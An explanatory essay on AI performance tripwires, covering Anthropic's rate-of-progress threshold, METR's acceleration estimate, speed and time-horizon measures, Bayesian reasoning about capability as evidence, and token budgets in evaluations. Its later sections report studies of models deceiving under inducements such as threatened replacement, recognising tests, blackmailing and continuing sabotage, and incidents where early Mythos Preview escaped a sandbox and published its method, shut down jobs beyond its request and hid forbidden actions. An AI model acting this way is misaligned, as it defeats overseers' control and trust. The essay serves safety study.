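# Rises in AI speed and capability as warning signs, and how tripwires on them are set

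## What a tripwire on AI performance is

A tripwire on AI performance is an agreement, made in advance, to take a particular step when a measurement of an AI system reaches a set level. AI companies write these agreements into their safety policies, outside evaluators carry out some of the measurements, and some people in the industry now want the practice written into law. The aim is to decide how to respond to a dangerous ability before anyone has a model with it, while there is still time to build safeguards.

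Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, maintains a tripwire on the pace of AI progress. It is part of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026. The tripwire addresses the concern that AI systems could take over, or dramatically speed up, the research that produces AI systems. Capabilities might then improve so fast that the other dangers in the policy, including help with chemical and biological weapons, would also develop very quickly. A *threat model* is a stated account of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm.

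Under this threat model, the *indicator* is the rate at which AI systems' overall capabilities improve. An indicator is something that people measure repeatedly because it may show a danger approaching. To judge whether the rate is unusual, Anthropic compares it with a *baseline*, the value it would expect if nothing unusual were happening. The new rate has to be double both parts of this baseline, which are the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations while AI contributed little to the research.

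Double the baseline is the *threshold*, the level at which a response is due. Anthropic counts a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes, but a doubling is not sufficient. It must also be plausible that the automation of research and engineering accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. (Anthropic would also consider the threshold met, whatever the rate of progress, if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.)

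The last part is the *response*, which in this tripwire is much less firm than the threshold. Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic says it will complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public goals and "not hard commitments". In the same row of the policy, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone.

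In November 2026 the measurement came close to the threshold of a doubling. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and development. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, in a remark quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by exactly how much. In the same statement, carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is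 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against its own policy. Even a carefully worded tripwire needs someone to declare that it has been crossed, and outsiders can hardly settle that here, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

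### Four meanings of "getting faster"

The rate in Anthropic's tripwire is one of at least four things people mean when they call AI faster, and these can change independently.

*Token rate* is the number of tokens a model produces per second. A token is a word or a piece of one. Token rate depends on the chips, the size of the model and how many users share the hardware. The same model will give the same answers sooner on better chips.

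*Completion time* is how long a system takes to finish a task. Roughly,

$$T = \frac{n}{r} + w$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the model needs, $r$ is its token rate and $w$ is the time it spends waiting, for example while a program runs. Imagine a model that writes 100 tokens per second and needs 60,000 of them for some task. It writes for ten minutes. A second model writes only 50 tokens per second but needs 12,000, and it writes for four. If each also waits ten minutes for code to run, the totals are 20 minutes and 14. The model with half the token rate finishes first, because it wastes less effort.

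*Time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To estimate it, evaluators time skilled people on a collection of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time $t$. A common form is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The stated success rate matters a great deal. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of just one hour.

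The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take people, not how long they take the model. A model with a four-hour horizon might need ten minutes for a four-hour task, or a whole day. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, gave an early example of this measure from METR, where he is policy director. METR had built research tasks meant to take people from the top laboratories eight hours, and the language models of the time did about as well as those people had done after two hours. Painter already expected models to master eight-hour tasks soon. Measuring capabilities remains difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in the rest of their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

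*Rate of progress* is how much new models improve on earlier ones per unit of calendar time. Anthropic's tripwire uses this measure, and the company defines doubling it as making two years of baseline progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of $3 \times 3 = 9$. Two such years multiply to $9 \times 9 = 81$, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in a single year, not an 18-fold one.

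Anthropic also warns against confusing a doubled rate of progress with a doubling of its researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not give twice the progress. METR's figures support this. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, on average. Such self-reports deserve some suspicion, but even half that figure is far above the 1.9-fold change in the pace of progress.

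### Capability and propensity

All four quantities measure a system's *capability*, meaning what it can do and how quickly, rather than its *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do. A model that could write a working cyberattack but reliably declines has the capability without the propensity.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its policy on sabotage by AI systems. The policy lists tests showing that models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage separately from evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage, and counts both as evidence for safety. Arguments that a model is unable to cause harm are simpler, but they weaken as models improve. Painter thought in early 2025 that developers were still relying on such arguments for nearly every threat, and that developers would have to prepare for a time when safety depends on monitoring, internal controls and alignment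 (making a system's aims match its developers' intentions).

For misuse, the tripwire is set on capability because the user supplies the intention. Holden Karnofsky pointed out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that users could "jailbreak" a model trained to refuse, using certain patterns of dialogue to get its help. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, may be able to undo the refusal training altogether. A model's tendency to refuse is therefore a weak defence once the capability exists. The reason differs for automated research, where models can speed up work without any ill will. The acceleration METR described came largely from people using models as research assistants.

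When the threat is that a model will act against its developers, its propensity to do so matters as much as its capability. A capability tripwire can then show only that it is time to examine that propensity closely.

### False alarms and missed signals

A tripwire, such as one meant to go off when a model can talk a novice through making a biological weapon, can err in two ways.

| | The danger is present | The danger is absent |
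|---|---|---|
| **The tripwire goes off** | Correct alarm: the model can guide a novice, and the developer adds safeguards | *False alarm*: the developer adds safeguards against an ability the model lacks |
| **The tripwire stays silent** | *Missed signal*: the model can guide a novice, and nobody responds | Correct silence: the model lacks the ability, and work goes on as before |

Karnofsky describes a typical cause of each error in his primer. A model may set off a false alarm by doing well on a test because it has memorised similar tasks from its training data. Testers may miss a signal if the model does badly because they prompted it poorly or withheld useful tools. Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*, and poor elicitation makes a test understate what the model can do.

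Anthropic's tripwire on the rate of progress is open to the same errors. If human researchers found an unusually good training method in a year when AI was also doing much of the routine work, the rate might double, and the company might raise a false alarm by plausibly but wrongly attributing the doubling to automation. If growth in computing power slowed just as AI took over much of the research, the total rate might hardly change, and the tripwire would not be triggered even though the process in the threat model was well under way. The policy requires only a plausible link to automation, which makes false alarms more likely, but it also requires a full doubling, which makes missed alarms more likely.

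A missed signal may leave a dangerous model without safeguards. A false alarm wastes money and time, and the sums in this industry are large. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Developers can leave a *safety buffer*, which means responding when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near instead of waiting until it is clearly there. They then miss fewer dangers but get more early or mistaken alarms.

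OpenAI went through both stages in 2026 with a model named Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. By September 1, OpenAI had run further evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws and develop attacks on them, even against many well-defended targets, without a human directing every stage. If the later tests had shown that Astra did not meet the threshold, the August announcement would have been a false alarm, but probably still worth making.

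### From shutdown switches to if-then commitments

The word "tripwire" also has an older, narrower use. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed tripwires among the ways to limit what an AI can do. He described a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on a system, perhaps without the system's knowledge, and shuts it down if it finds signs of dangerous activity. The tripwires in today's safety policies instead bind the company that builds the system.

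This later version took shape in early 2023, when, as Painter recounts, METR and advisers such as Paul Christiano worked out what to ask of AI companies. They wanted each company to name the abilities for which it would be unprepared, and to halt further development if a model reached them before the safeguards were ready. Karnofsky's primer called the general form an *if-then commitment*: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with a delay to deployment or development if necessary. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a companion paper, proposed candidates for X, along with criteria such as a plausible threat model. Karnofsky used "tripwire" for the capability alone. The wider sense, which includes the measurement and the response, is more useful for judging whether a tripwire will work, because a capability that nobody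 measures won't trigger a response.

People who disagree about the future can sign the same commitment, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects dangerous abilities within a year gets safeguards soon, while someone who thinks they will never arrive has agreed to little more than running some tests. Problems arise when several companies meet the "if" condition at once. Painter raised the case of a developer who believes that dangerous models are already widely available elsewhere, so stopping would not reduce the risk and might increase it. Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to everyone, and Anthropic gives much the same reason for this.

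Large developers' safety policies now take the if-then form, and Anthropic's current one dates from July 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which builds on its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. By August, the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

Both companies have since asked for thresholds that would bind their competitors too. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also delayed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, citing a higher standard of safety and not any specific incident. The delay may well be wise, but it is a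 judgement made at the time, and tripwires are meant to reduce reliance on such judgements. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests using how well a model predicts the next token as an indicator, alongside other evaluations, but does not propose a number for the first threshold.

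## When a rise in capability is evidence of a threat

A capability threshold is useful only if models that pass it are more likely to be dangerous than models that don't. How much more likely depends on how common dangerous models were to begin with and how often harmless models also pass it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two factors.

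### Bayes' rule and an invented example

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 2% corresponds to odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. If $D$ means that the danger is present and $E$ is the new measurement, then

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)}$$

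The left side is the odds of danger after the measurement. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the measurement, which come from the *base rate*, the prior probability of the danger. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the measurement is if the danger is present than if it is absent. When the ratio is 1, the measurement leaves the odds unchanged.

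Suppose that 2% of new models are dangerous in some way, and that capability jumps sharply in 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a jump raises the odds that a model is dangerous from 1/49 to 9/49, a probability of about 15.5%. Now suppose that speed rises in 60% of the dangerous models and 50% of the harmless ones, because better chips make all models faster. That likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so a rise in speed raises the probability from 2% to about 2.4%.

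| Sign | Dangerous models that show it (of 20) | Harmless models that show it (of 980) | Chance that a model showing it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in capability | 18 | 98 | 18/116, or 15.5% |
| Rise in speed | 12 | 490 | 12/502, or 2.4% |

A ratio of 9 is fairly strong evidence, but more than five in six of the models that show the jump are harmless, because harmless models are so much more common. With a base rate of 20% instead of 2%, the same jump would raise the probability to 69%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from a test is and still disagree about whether the model is probably dangerous. Whether 15.5% is enough to justify a response depends on how much harm false alarms and missed signals would do. If a model shows no jump, its probability of being dangerous falls from 2% to about 0.2%.

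Likelihood ratios for different signs can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent among harmless models and also among dangerous ones. Within each group, models that show one sign must be no more likely than the rest to show the other. Two such signs with a ratio of 9 each would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to 62%. Benchmark scores are not independent, because a model that improves at one kind of programming usually improves at others, so a second rising score adds much less evidence than the first.

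These percentages are invented, and nobody has the counts of dangerous and harmless models needed to replace them with real ones. They are useful because they show why anyone reading a capability chart needs to ask how likely the rise would be if the danger were absent. The answer differs a good deal depending on whether the claim is that a model can now enable serious harm, that it is disposed to do harm, or that AI is speeding up its own development.

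### Whether the model can enable serious harm

A rise in capability is direct evidence that a model can enable harm, because that claim is itself about capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners for defensive security work, reports two such rises. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a test built on those flaws, though without some of the browser's defences. Outside testers also found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which no other frontier model had done and which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours.

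A model without real hacking ability would almost never produce such results, so the likelihood ratio is very high. How far the ability extends is still uncertain, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and Mythos Preview failed a separate simulation of industrial control systems.

A rise in capability is weaker evidence of a threat when the test measures something further from the harm itself. Mythos Preview had more biology knowledge than its predecessors and gave people more help in writing a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. But it did worse than Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on a test of evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. Biologists with doctorates, and models working alone, also tried to construct a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical shortcomings. Anthropic concluded that the model did not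 reach the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Someone who had seen only an overall capability score would have been right to worry about cyberattacks but would probably have worried too much about new pathogens.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

An acceleration in AI progress is ambiguous evidence of a threat, because it could have several causes. Learning that one of them contributed makes the others less probable, which statisticians call *explaining away*.

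Suppose that in any given year there is a 10% chance that automated research sharply accelerates progress, and an independent 30% chance that a large increase in computing power does. Suppose too that either is sufficient and that nothing else could do it. The chance of an acceleration is then

$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.7) = 0.37$$

Someone who observes an acceleration should raise the probability of automation from 10% to $0.10/0.37$, or 27%. If they then learn that computing power jumped that year, the probability goes back to 10%, because the acceleration is no longer evidence of automation. If they learn instead that computing power did not jump, automation is the only explanation left, and the probability is 100%.

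An increase in computing power may explain only part of an acceleration in AI progress, which leaves some reason to suspect that AI is automating the research. The two causes are also linked, because a company with more computing power can run more AI systems as researchers. Finding that a company has added computing power therefore weakens the acceleration as evidence of automation, but also gives a new reason to expect automation.

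Under Anthropic's tripwire on the rate of progress, a doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for much of it. Anthropic names extra staff, extra computing power and "general productivity" as causes that would not count. The last exclusion will be hard to apply at a company whose employees do much of their work with AI, because a general gain in productivity may itself be a form of automation. Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, and Anthropic judged that they had causes other than automation, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

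People with different information can therefore draw different conclusions from the same chart. An outsider who sees only the acceleration can't improve on an estimate like the 27% in the example until they learn what the company bought, whom it hired and which methods it changed.

### Capability and intent

Whether a model is *disposed* to do harm is a different matter again, and one with a precedent in security studies. Defence analysts have long used the adage that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on disarmament by J. David Singer, where it takes this form:

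$$\text{Threat-Perception} = \text{Estimated Capability} \times \text{Estimated Intent}$$

Singer's formula multiplies a rival's estimated capability by its estimated hostile intent to give the threat it appears to pose. The perceived threat is therefore zero if either estimate is zero, as with a rival that has a huge arsenal but seems to have no hostile intent, or a hostile rival that seems to have no weapons. Both estimates could be badly wrong.

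The case for treating a rise in capability as alarming starts from the fact that a model can't do harm without the capability to do it. Let $D$ mean that a model is dangerous and $E$ that it has a particular ability. If every dangerous model must have that ability, then $P(E \mid D) = 1$, and the likelihood ratio is $1/P(E \mid \text{not } D)$, which is at least 1. Learning that a model has the ability therefore can't lower the probability that it is dangerous, though it may raise it only slightly or not at all.

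Intent is also much harder to observe. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of research on deception by language models, notes that this effect grows as models get larger. If so, estimates of intent become less reliable as estimates of capability rise. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic had also delayed wide internal use of the model for a 24-hour safety review, but the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which the company discovered only once staff were using the model under monitoring. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, asserts that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably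 as models scale. On that view, anyone who waits for clear evidence of bad intent before taking precautions may wait too long.

The argument against treating a rise in capability as evidence of a threat is that nearly every new model is more capable than the one before, which is why developers release it. An alarm triggered by any improvement would go off at almost every launch and provide little evidence of danger. If all dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones are better than the last model, the likelihood ratio is about 1.05, and an improvement raises the probability of danger only from 2% to 2.1%.

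If the alarm responded only to unusually large rises, fewer harmless models would set it off. This would help show what a model can do, but not what it is disposed to do, unless badly disposed models improve faster than well-disposed ones, and it is unclear why they would. Models differ from states in this respect. A government that builds missiles has decided to build them, and the decision may reveal something about its plans. The decision to make a language model more capable is its developer's, so the rise is at most evidence about the developer's intentions.

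The arguments for and against alarm are compatible. If threat is the product of two factors, a rise in capability can increase the threat by increasing one factor, even though it gives almost no evidence about the other.

### Whether misbehaviour rises with capability

Since late 2025, researchers have tested in several ways whether more capable models behave worse, mostly by comparing many models at once, and on the whole they have found little connection. If there were a connection, whatever its cause, a rise in capability would be evidence about a model's disposition.

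*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how prone models were to unsafe behaviour when acting as agents, and compared this with their LMArena ratings, a common measure of general ability. The correlation between capability and safety was about 0.10, so capability explained about 1% of the variation in safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top in capability but among the worst in safety, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, behaved much better. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had twelve frontier models run competing businesses in a simulation. A model's capability rank did not predict how often it misbehaved towards the others, and stronger models did not single out weaker ones to exploit.

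Something similar holds for a milder failing, pursuing the wrong task. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compared how well 14 models identify what a user wants done. Even on shopping tasks that all of the models could carry out, their scores for identifying the right task ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. Models that did well in one domain tended to do well in others, which suggests a fairly stable trait. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also treats propensity as separate from capability. Adding measured propensities to measured capabilities slightly improved predictions of models' performance.

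One result at first suggested that more capable models behave worse. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Across 21 models, the rank correlation between capability and avoiding this behaviour was −0.44, so the more capable models tended to do worse. The researchers then added 19 more models. The correlation was +0.07 among the added models and −0.16 among all 40, with an uncertainty interval for the full set that still included −0.44. Within individual developers' models, it averaged close to zero. The analysis was exploratory, and it measured capability by tests of knowledge, which may miss skill at planning or using tools. Models with similar knowledge differed in safety from one company to another,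 which gives some reason to suspect that the developer matters more than capability.

#### Deception under inducement

The most detailed recent comparison, *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the answer depends on the task. *DecepEval* gave nine models 1,532 tasks, each in two versions. One version described routine work, and the other added a reason to deceive, such as a threat of replacement, a reward, a gap in the checks or a conflict with another goal. The model always had the relevant facts, so that testers could tell deception from incompetence. For example, if a tool reported that a file did not exist, they checked whether the model claimed to have downloaded it anyway.

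In tasks with tools, the more capable models generally deceived less when given a reason to. In coding they deceived slightly more. In long tasks with many steps, most models deceived so often that capability could hardly make a difference. Here are the rates for a weaker and a stronger model from each of two companies, in the version with a reason to deceive:

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
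|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (weaker) | 66.6% | 28.0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (stronger) | 36.0% | 64.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (weaker) | 78.4% | 43.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (stronger) | 80.6% | 21.9% | 99.5% |

In coding, the stronger Claude model deceived more than twice as often as the weaker one, while the stronger DeepSeek model deceived half as often as its weaker counterpart. It is hard to draw a general law from such mixed results, and nine models is a very small sample. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, but it vanished when they had 18. A quarter of random seven-model samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The judge in *DecepEval* was Claude Fable 5, which might matter for the three Claude models it assessed, although its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators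 97% of the time on a sample of 100.

*DecepEval* also shows why testers should be cautious when a test suggests that a model is disposed to behave well. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1% of long tasks under routine conditions and in 99.6% when it had a reason to. Testers who ran only the routine version would have ranked it among the most honest models.

#### Newer models and larger models

A model can be more capable because it is larger or because it is newer, and these may have opposite effects on the threat it poses. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) placed models partway through a misaligned course of action to see whether they would continue. GPT-5.2 declined about 94% of the time, against 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the results better than size. Claude 4.5 Haiku did better than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is larger but slightly older, and the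 paper suggests more recent safety training as the likely reason.

A similar split appears in susceptibility to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found signs that susceptibility depends on size, in line with earlier work in which larger models were more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the two newest of the eight models it compared were the least susceptible, though the trend was not consistent across the rest.

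Newer models aren't always better behaved, either. Anthropic reports that when outside evaluators primed Mythos Preview with earlier turns in which it appeared to have sabotaged its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as previous models to continue the sabotage. Developers' training choices seem to explain these results better than capability does. A rise in capability is therefore probably little evidence either way about whether a model is disposed to do harm, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

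#### Rarer failures with worse consequences

Measuring only the rate of misbehaviour can also miss a change in its kind. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, with their standard versions. The reasoning models engaged in much less strategic deception, but their rate of openly misaligned actions rose to around 80%.

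Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a change in severity. Anthropic described it as the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, with deception-related behaviour less than half as frequent as in Opus 4.6. Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. To explain why, the company compared it to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, its methods are harder for users to follow, and people give it more freedom because it usually does well.

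The incidents fit this explanation. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method, unprompted, on several obscure public websites. When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation job, it took down all similar jobs across the company, despite warnings to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Anthropic believes that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own. The company saw no failures this severe in the final version. These findings are unflattering to Anthropic, but they are its own account of its product.

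Singer's multiplication roughly shows how both of Anthropic's claims could be true. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but people give it five times as many tasks and each failure does twice as much damage. The expected harm is then $0.5 \times 5 \times 2 = 5$ times as large, although the model's disposition has improved. A tripwire set only on the rate of misbehaviour per task would not be triggered.

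## Processing speed as a warning sign

An AI model's token rate depends mostly on the equipment and settings a company uses to run it, so it has limited value as a warning sign, even though any user can measure it with little more than a clock. It also differs from the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks, and from tests that score how much a model can speed up a piece of code.

### What sets the token rate

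A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. On most hardware the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. If a model uses $M$ bytes of weights per token and the memory supplies $B$ bytes per second, then the token rate for a single user can't exceed

$$r_{\max} = \frac{B}{M}$$

A model that uses 100 gigabytes of weights per token, on chips that read 5,000 gigabytes per second, can write at most 50 tokens per second. Faster memory raises this limit, and so does lower numerical precision (storing each weight with fewer digits). Halving the storage per weight doubles the limit to 100 tokens per second. The extra rounding slightly alters the model's calculations, so its answers may also change, usually for the worse.

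Cerebras (2026), which makes a chip out of an entire silicon wafer, points out that adding more chips speeds up a model only up to a point. Chips that share the work on each layer must synchronise after every layer, and eventually synchronising takes more time than the extra chips save. Cerebras's own design keeps the weights in memory right beside the processors and passes only intermediate results from one wafer to the next.

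Companies usually process requests in *batches*, so that one reading of the weights serves many users. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) explains that each step gives every user in the batch one new token, and that a larger batch makes the step longer. Suppose a step takes 20 milliseconds with 32 users and 40 milliseconds with 128. The larger batch doubles the total output, from 1,600 tokens per second to 3,200, but halves each user's rate, from 50 to 25. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, treats this as a choice between cheap tokens and fast ones. A company can sell higher speed on the same chips by putting fewer users in each batch and charging them more.

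#### Drafting with a smaller model

*Speculative decoding* speeds up a large model by having a small, fast model draft several tokens ahead. The large model then checks the draft in a single pass, which takes about as long as generating one token because it has to read its weights only once.

The check compares the small model's probability for each drafted token, $q$, with the large model's, $p$. The system accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave less probability than the large model did.

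Suppose the large model would write "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the small model drafts "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. The system accepts a drafted "yes" with probability $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, so accepted "yes" drafts make up 60% of the output. The rejected drafts, 20% of the total, become "no", which together with the 20% drafted as "no" makes 40%. The output has exactly the large model's proportions, although the small model wrote most of it.

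The gain in speed depends on how often the two models agree. If the system accepts each drafted token with probability $\alpha$ and the draft has $k$ tokens, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the expected number of tokens per pass as

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 5$, this comes to about 3.7. The real gain is smaller because drafting also takes time. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026), a test on consumer hardware, found no detectable difference between speculative and ordinary output, but only two of its configurations ran faster.

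Some newer methods relax the check and accept tokens that the large model would have rejected. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) tested five such methods on twelve pairs of models. At their loosest settings, the methods accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per pass, on average, but the answers were 1.54 times as long, which cancelled most of the saving. Accuracy often fell too. On competition mathematics, one method cut the number of passes by 45%, which would have looked like an improvement to someone watching only speed, but its accuracy fell from 70% to 23%.

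### One model at two speeds

In August 2026, OpenAI began offering its model GPT-5.6 Sol at two speeds. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard rate, which implies a standard rate of about 54 tokens per second. The fast version runs on Cerebras chips. According to Cerebras, the two versions use the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings, and differ only in hardware.

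Whole tasks speed up by less than the token rate. Cerebras reports that Ultrafast finished a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, and questions from a difficult academic exam 6.9 times as fast. Waiting explains at least part of the gap. If writing became 14 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 5.6-fold gain means that writing had taken a fraction $f$ of the original time, where

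$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{14} = \frac{1}{5.6}$$

This gives $f \approx 0.88$. The other 12% would be time spent on things like running programs, which faster chips for the model don't shorten. The real share may be lower, because 14 is the maximum gain, not the average.

Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers a smaller speed-up, up to 2.5 times the usual token rate on models including Claude Opus 5.5, at a higher price and with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". The delay before the first token stays about the same, so short answers gain little. Claude Opus 5 normally writes 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so its fast mode should reach about 130.

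These claims come from companies with a commercial interest in them, but they are plausible because a faster chip that does the same arithmetic should give the same answers, apart from small rounding differences. A customer who inferred from a 14-fold jump in speed that OpenAI had built a far more capable model would be wrong. Companies speed up both weak and strong models, so a faster token rate is almost no evidence of new ability (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

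### Longer reasoning does raise ability

A model can also use more tokens on a task, which often lets it solve harder problems because it can explore more approaches, test its work and recover from mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this effect on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The model must complete 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

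AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, plots the average number of attack steps each model completed against the tokens it had used, up to 100 million. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so AISI expects it would have done better with a larger budget. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes an updated version of the chart, in which older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest climb steeply after the first million tokens.

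By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed the simulation of industrial control systems that the earlier version had failed.

The token budget can determine whether a test detects an ability at all. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A tripwire set at, say, eight hours would go off only at the larger budget, even though the model is the same. The budget also affects the apparent rate of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the trend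 was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

Extra tokens bring diminishing returns. In AISI's earlier work on hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so going from 10 million tokens to 100 million helped only about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. On a set of medical questions, where a model can't easily check its own answers, extra tokens soon stopped helping. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period it examined. It also estimated that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute with more reasoning takes about 25 times as much compute when the model runs.

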